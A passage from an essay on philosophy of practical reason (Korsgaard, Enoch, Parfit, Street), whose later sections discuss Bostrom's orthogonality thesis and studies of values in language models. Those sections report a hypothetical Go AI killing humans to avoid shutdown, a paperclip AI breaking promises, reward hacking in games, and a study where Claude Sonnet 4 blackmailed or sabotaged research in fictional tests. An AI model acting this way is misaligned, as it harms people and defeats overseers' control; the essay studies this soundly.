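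For step 5, Korsgaard drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that only they could understand. She thought that reasons cannot be private either. When someone shouts "Stop, you're hurting me", she argued, I can't hear it as mere noise, and once I understand it, I have to treat it as a reason. However, someone can understand a reason without sharing it. The enemy knows why the patient wants to live, and he could use this knowledge to plan the patient's death.

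In *The Reasons We Can Share*, Korsgaard argues that values are *intersubjective*, meaning that they would not exist without agents, but that agents can share them. One person's interests become a value for others because of the attitude they take towards each other. She then asks why everyone should have to share a value, since friendships, marriages and local communities may also create values. Her view explains well why friends have reasons to help each other. But the enemy does not take that attitude towards the patient, so Korsgaard needs the argument from humanity to show that he must.

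If Korsgaard's argument succeeded, it would establish both a required end and a constraint. The enemy would have to value the patient as a human being, and this would limit what he could do to the patient for the sake of anything else.

### Agents and shmagents

Korsgaard's approach is a form of *constitutivism*, the view that certain norms bind people because following them is part of what it is to act. The philosopher David Enoch raised the best-known objection to it in 2006. He granted, for the sake of argument, that only someone with the aims Korsgaard describes counts as an agent. He then imagined someone who is told this and is happy to be a *shmagent*, a creature that lacks whatever is essential to agency but is otherwise as much like an agent as possible.

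Enoch compared agency with chess. Perhaps someone who moves the pieces without trying to checkmate her opponent is not playing chess. But that gives her a reason to try for checkmate only if she has a reason to play chess rather than a similar game without that aim. In the same way, Enoch argued, an aim that is essential to agency gives a person reasons only if she has a reason to be an agent. Constitutivists had hoped to explain all reasons by the nature of agency, but they would then need a reason that does not come from it.

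This objection, unlike the others to Korsgaard, grants all five of her steps. It also applies to Gewirth, since he too relies on what people must accept because they are agents.

Constitutivists reply that agency differs from chess because nobody can escape it. A person can leave a chess game to do something else, but leaving is itself an action. Even someone who decides to do nothing all day has decided it for some reason. And if a shmagent asks "Why should I be an agent?", she is asking for a reason, which on this view only an agent can do.

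Enoch returned to the debate in *Shmagency revisited* (2011), arguing that being unable to avoid an activity does not give someone a reason to care about succeeding at it. A man who can't stop playing chess may still wonder whether he has any reason to win. A sceptic has to use reasoning to state her doubts, but this does not defeat them. She can borrow her opponent's standards to show that they do not support themselves, just as people assume a claim in order to refute it. The doubt does not require a real shmagent either, since ordinary agents can ask whether the aims they can't help having are worth having.

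In *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, Hille Paakkunainen rejects Enoch's demand for a reason to be an agent. She argues that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if they had no reason to be agents. This seems right, since being a mother may give a woman reasons to look after her son even if she had no reason to become a mother. But the example works because we already think parenthood matters. To answer the rest of Enoch's objection, constitutivists still have to explain why the aims of agency matter.

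Constitutivists also need agency to be inescapable and to require moral ends, and these two requirements are in tension. If agency means only pursuing goals in light of one's beliefs, it may be inescapable, but someone who does not value everyone's humanity can still be a perfectly good agent. If agency includes valuing everyone's humanity, that person is a bad agent or not an agent at all, but agency is then not inescapable, because the person can still make plans and carry them out.

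### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Parfit did not try to show that people are committed to anything by acting. He described a preference in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that he expected nearly everyone to find irrational, and argued from that:

1. A man cares about his future in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day.
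2. He has no false beliefs. He knows that he will be the one who suffers, and that it will hurt as much as it would on a Wednesday.
3. His preferences are consistent.
4. His preference for agony on Tuesday is still irrational.
5. So a preference can be irrational in itself, because of what the person prefers.

Parfit later used such cases to defend his view that everyone has a reason to avoid agony.

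One reply is to reject step 3. *examples of irrational desires* (2007), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Chappell, argues that the preference is irrational because it is arbitrary and fails to treat like cases alike. A more coherent set of desires would treat pain on Tuesdays like pain on any other day. If so, the man violates a coherence requirement, and we can call him irrational without judging any single preference on its own. But calling Tuesday and Wednesday like cases assumes that the day of the week should make no difference to him. As Broome argued about Maurice's holidays, this is already a judgment about which preferences are rational.

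The philosopher Sharon Street rejected step 4. In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she argued that the man seems irrational only because Parfit says so little about him. According to Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street distinguished two ways of filling in the story.

In one version of Parfit's example, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he schedules a painful operation for Tuesday, and on Tuesday he tries desperately to cancel it. He is like several people in conflict within one body, which makes it hard to say who is being irrational. This version is close to Parfit's original, in which the man cares in the normal way about what is happening to him while it is Tuesday.

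In the other version, the man, whom Street calls Indy, does not care about pain on Tuesdays even while he is feeling it. Perhaps because of an odd evolutionary history, he becomes detached from pain every Tuesday, like a Buddhist monk who stays calm while walking on hot coals. When we imagine Indy in detail, he no longer seems to be making a mistake, because he is a different kind of creature and so has different reasons from ours.

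Chappell objects that Indy does not really suffer on Tuesdays, so he may be avoiding suffering as sensibly as anyone else. To test this, Chappell offers him a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, both produced by a machine. On Tuesday, the machine would first make him believe it was Wednesday, so that he felt the suffering fully instead of becoming detached. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's original man.

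This shows that Street's example depended largely on Indy's calm. But Street could accept that a man who chose Tuesday would be coherent, very strange, and not mistaken. She took the same view of other *ideally coherent eccentrics*, including a Caligula who wants above all to torture people and has thought his values through without finding any conflict among them. On her view, he has reason to torture people, though the rest of us have excellent reasons to stop him.

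A desire-based theory could explain the version in which the man's preferences change by saying that he has a reason on Monday to avoid the operation because he will desperately want to avoid it on Tuesday. But then it has to count future desires that he does not care about now, as Nagel required. It also does not explain what is wrong with someone who never starts to mind the pain. *The Politics of the Self* describes a more extreme indifference, in creatures whose lives consist of very brief parts that do not care about one another. Parfit would probably say that each part ignores reasons that the others' suffering gives it, while Street could say that these creatures simply have different reasons.

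If Parfit is right that it is irrational to be indifferent to one's own pain on future Tuesdays, reason forbids at least one preference. This would refute Hume's claim that no preference is contrary to reason, but it would not show that people must care about each other. Parfit also described a man who cares about other people only if they live within a mile of him. His indifference to everyone else looks as arbitrary as indifference to Tuesdays. An egoist also limits his concern, in his case to himself, but most people do not find the difference between oneself and others as trivial as the difference between Tuesday and Wednesday. The egoist dislikes his own pain on every day of the week, so the Tuesday argument does not show that he is irrational.

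### Whether each side only restates its intuition

Parfit thinks indifference to Tuesdays is irrational, and Street thinks it need not be. It may seem that neither has given the other a reason to change their mind. Robert Adams noticed something similar in an earlier argument of Parfit's. Parfit had criticised the theory that each person should pursue his own good because it treats some differences as important and not others. But his own view did this too, and he could only say that his distinctions were obviously right. Adams replied in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (1989) that this "carries us back to the appeal to intuition".

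Street claims that her own theory does not rest on such intuitions. She holds that something is a reason for a person if the judgment that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgments about reasons. If Ann judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, and a plane is the only way to get there, then by her own standards she has a reason to board one. Street thinks that this follows from what it is to value something, and that nobody who fully understood the situation could sincerely judge otherwise.

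Selim Berker identifies a gap in this argument in *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a Harvard seminar handout. Suppose Ann judges that *Bob* has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately. By her standards, Bob has a reason to board a plane. But if she is wrong about Bob, he has no such reason. So a person's standards do not always determine what someone has reason to do. Street has to add that they do when the person is judging her own case. That may be true, but it is a substantive claim about reasons that does not follow from what valuing is.

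Conflicts between a person's judgments raise the same issue. In another of Berker's examples, Beth judges that she has conclusive reason to eat the chili in front of her, and also that she has conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. She does not know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she has a fatal allergy. Street would say that the judgment Beth holds more deeply takes precedence, because it is more truly hers. Most people would agree that Beth should leave the chili, but the claim that her deepest values determine her reasons is another claim about reasons that someone could deny.

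Both sides therefore start from intuitions, and which intuition is harder to give up can depend on the case. Rejecting Parfit's means accepting that a man who understands exactly what agony will be like may have no reason to avoid it, whereas rejecting Street's means accepting that someone may have reasons he would never recognise, however well he thought. Most people will find the first claim harder to believe when they imagine the agony, but they may find the second harder to believe when the supposed reason is to join the army, as in Owen Wingrave's case. It would be surprising if the same answer were right for both cases.

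### How anyone could know such truths

Parfit believed that there are irreducible truths about reasons, and that these do not depend on anyone's attitudes. Parfit (2001) admits that saying a reason counts in favour of something hardly defines it, because "counts in favour of" just means "gives a reason for". He thinks that the concept of a reason, like that of time, is too basic to define in other terms.

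That is not a serious problem by itself, since every chain of definitions has to stop somewhere. It is harder to explain how people could find out which facts are reasons, since no instrument can detect a reason. Nagel suggested a method in his 1979 Tanner Lectures, published as *The Limits of Objectivity*. We step back from our own point of view, include ourselves in the world we are considering, and ask which of our apparent reasons we can still endorse. Some will turn out to be mere appearances, and we may discover new reasons. Nagel compared this to the way people learn about the physical world by correcting how it appears to them.

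Nagel also warned that no test that leaves values out could show that values are objective. He accepted that people who step back might reach different conclusions, including that nothing matters. The comparison with physics is weakest here, because two physicists who disagree can often design an experiment to decide between them. If the enemy steps back and still endorses the patient's death, Nagel can only ask him to look again.

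Street pressed the problem further in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Our ancestors were more likely to survive and have children if they avoided injury and looked after their young, so it is no surprise that we think we have reasons to do these things. Realists have to say how this influence is related to the independent truths they believe in:

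- If there is no relation, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if evolution had led us to the truth.
- If there is a relation, the obvious proposal is that our ancestors survived because they could perceive these truths. But biologists can explain the same facts without mentioning such truths. Creatures who cared for their young left more descendants, whether or not they had any reason to care.

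Some realists have looked for another relation between our beliefs about value and the truths about it. Enoch has proposed that survival is at least somewhat good. If so, when evolution pushed our ancestors towards valuing what helped them survive, it also pushed them towards many true beliefs about value, though nobody perceived those truths directly. Similarly, a realist about pain can say that evolution made us hate agony, and that agony really is bad.

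Street objects that this explanation assumes a truth about value in order to explain how we know such truths. Creatures that had evolved to be indifferent to what happens to them on Tuesdays could argue in the same way that evolution had luckily led them to the correct view. Realists answer that people also cannot show that their eyesight is reliable without relying on their senses. This is a fair reply to someone who demands a proof that assumes nothing. But we can explain how a tree causes someone to see it, whereas irreducible truths about reasons do not seem to cause anything.

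Realists often compare reasons to numbers, which do not cause anything, though people still know that seven is prime. The comparison helps realists because it shows that knowledge does not always require a causal link. But a tribe that made mistakes in arithmetic would run short of food or build bridges that fell down, while a person who is wrong about irreducible reasons may never have this kind of trouble. Parfit's man suffers on Tuesdays, which the rest of us count as evidence of his mistake, but he expected the pain and chose it anyway.

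## Whether greater intelligence would bring particular goals

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out his *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any terminal value. The name comes from geometry, where a point's position on one of two orthogonal axes does not limit its position on the other. By "intelligence" Bostrom meant skill at predicting, planning and working out means to ends, and he explained this using Parfit's example of a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit thought this indifference irrational, but the man could still be very clever. He could predict how much an operation on Tuesday would hurt, compare surgeons and find the cheapest one.

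An AI might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi for ever. Bostrom thought we find such goals incredible because we generalise from human minds, which are all much alike. He borrowed an example from Yudkowsky about the covers of old science fiction magazines, which showed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, as if a giant insect would find women attractive.

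The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending this modest claim and then relying on a much stronger one about how likely hostile AI is. The criticism is fair, because even if a superintelligent agent could want only paperclips, nearly all of those people build might want something better.

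### What the thesis takes from Hume

Someone might object that a very intelligent agent would discover what is good, and that this belief would move it to act well. The Humean theory of motivation blocks this objection, but Bostrom did not want his thesis to depend on Hume, and gave three ways in which it could be true even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves:

- A strong enough standing desire for something else could override these beliefs.
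- An agent could be extremely intelligent without acquiring them.
- Engineers might build a powerful planning system so alien that it had nothing like human beliefs or desires.

Bostrom also allowed that there may be moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them. An agent could still plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to understand them fully. A rationalist can therefore accept the orthogonality thesis and still say that a paperclip maximiser is not fully rational. So the thesis, even if true, does not help Humeans against Parfit.

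### Armstrong's arguments and the exceptions

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be less intelligent will not stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is cannot function. Bostrom had also noted that a very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals. Armstrong sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence or are unmanageably complex, and argues that highly intelligent agents could exist with more or less any other goal.

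One of his arguments starts from AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives. Nobody could build AIXI, because no computer can carry out its calculations. But we can imagine giving an agent like it some goal *G* and asking it to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue *G*. Anyone who denies that an intelligent machine could have this goal has to say that this designer would fail. They also have to say that a human society with a strong motive, vast resources and a million years could neither build such a machine nor pursue *G* itself. This is hard to believe, since people will work at almost anything if the reward or the threat is big enough.

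Armstrong's other main argument concerns an *Oracle*, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about what would happen:

1. Suppose that people can build an Oracle.
2. They connect it to an AI of roughly human ability that has goal *G*.
3. This AI asks what each of its possible actions would lead to, and chooses the one that best achieves *G*.
4. The combined system is superintelligent and has goal *G*.

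Anyone who rejects the thesis must therefore hold that Oracles are impossible. Yet any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions, and it would be strange if it lost this skill whenever its goal changed. A critic could reply that an Oracle would come to care about ethics and refuse to help a murderer. But an Oracle that refuses has goals of its own, and the critic would still have to show that nobody could build an Oracle that only makes predictions.

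Armstrong quotes an online commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* argues that it never would, because intelligence helps an agent reach its goals but does not supply them, just as a more detailed map does not give a traveller a destination. On this account, the world can correct an agent's beliefs, but new desires must come from earlier desires or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than any human, can derive a desire to move a pawn from its desire for a winning position, but not a desire to make paperclips.

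This view is close to Sinhababu's view of human reasoning, so a rationalist who rejects his will reject this one too. It also allows that training can give a system new goals.

### Petersen on agents that settle their own goals

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) thinks that an agent which has to work out its own goals might become ethical in the process. Even "maximise paperclips" is too vague to program, since it doesn't specify whether staples count, or whether a clip counts if it is only 20 nanometres long and could never hold paper. Programmers cannot answer every such question in advance, so the machine has to settle the rest itself. Petersen suggests it can do so by looking for the version of its goal that fits best with everything else it believes and wants, a solution that resembles Wiggins's account of vague ends. It may seem that any standard the machine used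 to judge its final goal would be its real final goal, but Petersen considers coherence too formal to count as a goal.

Petersen then argues as follows:

1. A coherent agent makes plans that its future selves will carry out.
2. Software can copy and redesign itself, so there is no sharp line between its future self and a separate successor with the same goal.
3. What matters is therefore the line of purpose that connects them, and this line also runs backwards to the agent's human designers.
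4. So the agent has to consider why its designers wanted paperclips. It will conclude that they wanted useful ones, which requires people and paper.
5. The designers' goals are connected to other people's in the same way. The agent therefore looks for a goal that coheres with everyone's, which is roughly what ethical reasoning is.

Step 3 is doubtful. An agent can know what its makers wanted without wanting it too. Children often know exactly what their parents want them to become, and some choose something else. Petersen cannot rely on coherence alone, because he accepts that a coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering seems possible. Coherence also does not determine whose goals the agent must fit its own to, so someone has to decide that.

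Petersen gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. His argument does not cover goals simple enough to program completely, such as making as many objects as possible of one exact shape and alloy. It does show that the line between means and final goals is less clear than the thesis implies, at least for an agent whose goal starts out vague.

### Whether "intelligence" changes its meaning

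Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is one premise in a well-known argument that AI threatens human survival. The other premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept both premises but think that "intelligence" means something different in each. In the premise about control, it means *general* intelligence, an ability like ours that extends to nearly every subject, whereas in the orthogonality thesis it means only *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to achieve given goals. If they are right, the argument is invalid.

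They illustrate the problem with a superintelligent program for playing Go. People who fear AI expect the program to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. If the program can think beyond the game about its power supply, it seems arbitrary to say that it could not also ask whether winning matters.

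Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that an intelligent machine could ask whether to change its goal, but would judge the change by the goal it already has. A paperclip maximiser that considers protecting ecosystems instead would ask which goal would lead to more paperclips, and would nearly always keep the old one. Häggström adds that intelligence includes avoiding false conclusions. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", it is false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins.

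The point about "better" is hasty, since a superintelligent program could surely understand the word as we do. A rationalist will also deny that an agent can assess a goal only by the goals it already has. Häggström concedes that his reasoning here is somewhat circular. It would fail if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them would make it act accordingly. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds. He also mentions a possibility, which he credits to Armstrong, that the goals of superintelligent agents would settle at one of several end points, far fewer than the number of possible goals.

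### Whether moral understanding brings good goals

Railton has suggested that learning about the world and learning to respond to what matters ethically may depend on each other. Part of his evidence is that psychopaths have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. If he is right, a system that learned enough to become superintelligent would normally acquire moral abilities too, and removing them might damage its other abilities.

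In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung replies, like the commenters who discussed the paperclip maximiser, that moral understanding does not entail moral motivation. Internalists, who think that moral judgments motivate by themselves, may object, but they already have to account for *amoralists*, people who know a lot about ethics and do not care about it. Strict internalists say that an amoralist who calls killing wrong does not sincerely judge it to be wrong. They would have to say the same about an AI that calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, and Dung remarks that this is "not comforting".

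This answers anyone who thinks that intelligence guarantees good goals. It is less effective against Railton, who is talking about what would normally happen. "Responding" to someone's suffering could mean noticing it or minding it, and perhaps systems that learn to notice it usually learn to mind it too.

Dung has some evidence that greater intelligence need not bring particular goals. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise a reward that its designers specify, and the method works for nearly any reward. Some systems have learned to collect points in a video game by moving in circles instead of playing properly. Dung leaves open whether the method would still work for nearly any reward in a system able to handle a wide range of real tasks. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that it would not, and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic, because what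 an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This explains why knowledge and values developed together in animals, but an engineer does not have to choose survival as the reward.

### An agent with cause to change its goal

Häggström's paperclip maximiser nearly always keeps its goal, but there are exceptions. Suppose Alice can help an AI that wants only paperclips. Her help would bring it 100 paperclips, and in return it promises her a reward that would leave it with 20 fewer. Once she has helped, the AI can keep all 100 by breaking its promise, so it will. Alice foresees this and refuses to help, and the AI gets nothing. But if the AI visibly rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise counts as a loss of more than 20 paperclips, Alice can trust it, and it ends up with 80.

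This example, with the numbers added, comes from an early draft of a paper by Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*. They distinguish two versions of Bostrom's thesis:

- *Strong:* In any environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal.
- *Weak:* For more or less any such pair, there is some environment in which they are compatible.

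The example counts only against the strong version. When other powerful agents can inspect an AI's utility function, a more intelligent AI is more likely to see the advantage of changing it, so its goal depends partly on its intelligence. Miller and colleagues think many AIs in a fiercely competitive environment might end up with nearly the same utility function, one suited to survival. An AI far more powerful than anyone else would not need other agents' trust and could keep its original goal, so the example does not refute the weak version.

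This gives rationalists little support. The AI does acquire a new terminal value, but only because its old one gave it a reason to change, as with MacIntosh's prisoner who comes to care about keeping agreements.

### Evidence from language models

Researchers have begun to measure values in language models. *Utility Engineering* tested 23 models by making them choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. More capable models had more coherent preferences. The largest ones preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. But their preferences were not always better. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

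The models' preferences also became more alike as capability increased. The researchers suspect that this happened because the models had learned from much of the same text, rather than because intelligence leads to particular values. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found instead that more capable models differed more from one another, and from a representative sample of people, on a survey from moral psychology. Both findings may be right, since the two studies used different questions, but they do not show that greater capability brings any one set of values.

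*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) reports that a model understood the ethics of the paperclip scenario, and treats this as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis. Dung's distinction applies here, because a model can understand why the maximiser is dangerous whatever its own goals are. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) gives Railton some support. It found that moral distinctions appear in models' internal activity during their initial training on text, and that later training modifies these patterns. But altering the patterns also changed a model's moral behaviour, so learning the distinctions had not fixed how it would act.

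In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on reasons changes conduct more than training on examples alone. They put Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar cases in which an AI behaved well reduced this only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this training reduced it to about 1%.

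The researchers got the same improvement from a set of conversations about one twenty-eighth the size, in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader test of misbehaviour. The advice had to be good, because the rate was 19% when the researchers left out a final step that rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The reasons may not explain all of the wider effect, since the conversations also had a different setting from the test cases.

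Training a model on reasons differs from persuading it, because training adjusts the model's parameters to make it more likely to produce text like the examples, whether or not the reasons in them are sound. To test for persuasion, researchers could present the model with a good argument and an equally fluent bad one, without retraining it, and check whether only the good one changes its conduct in many situations. Even if the model passed, a Humean could say that the argument had appealed to values the model already had from its training.
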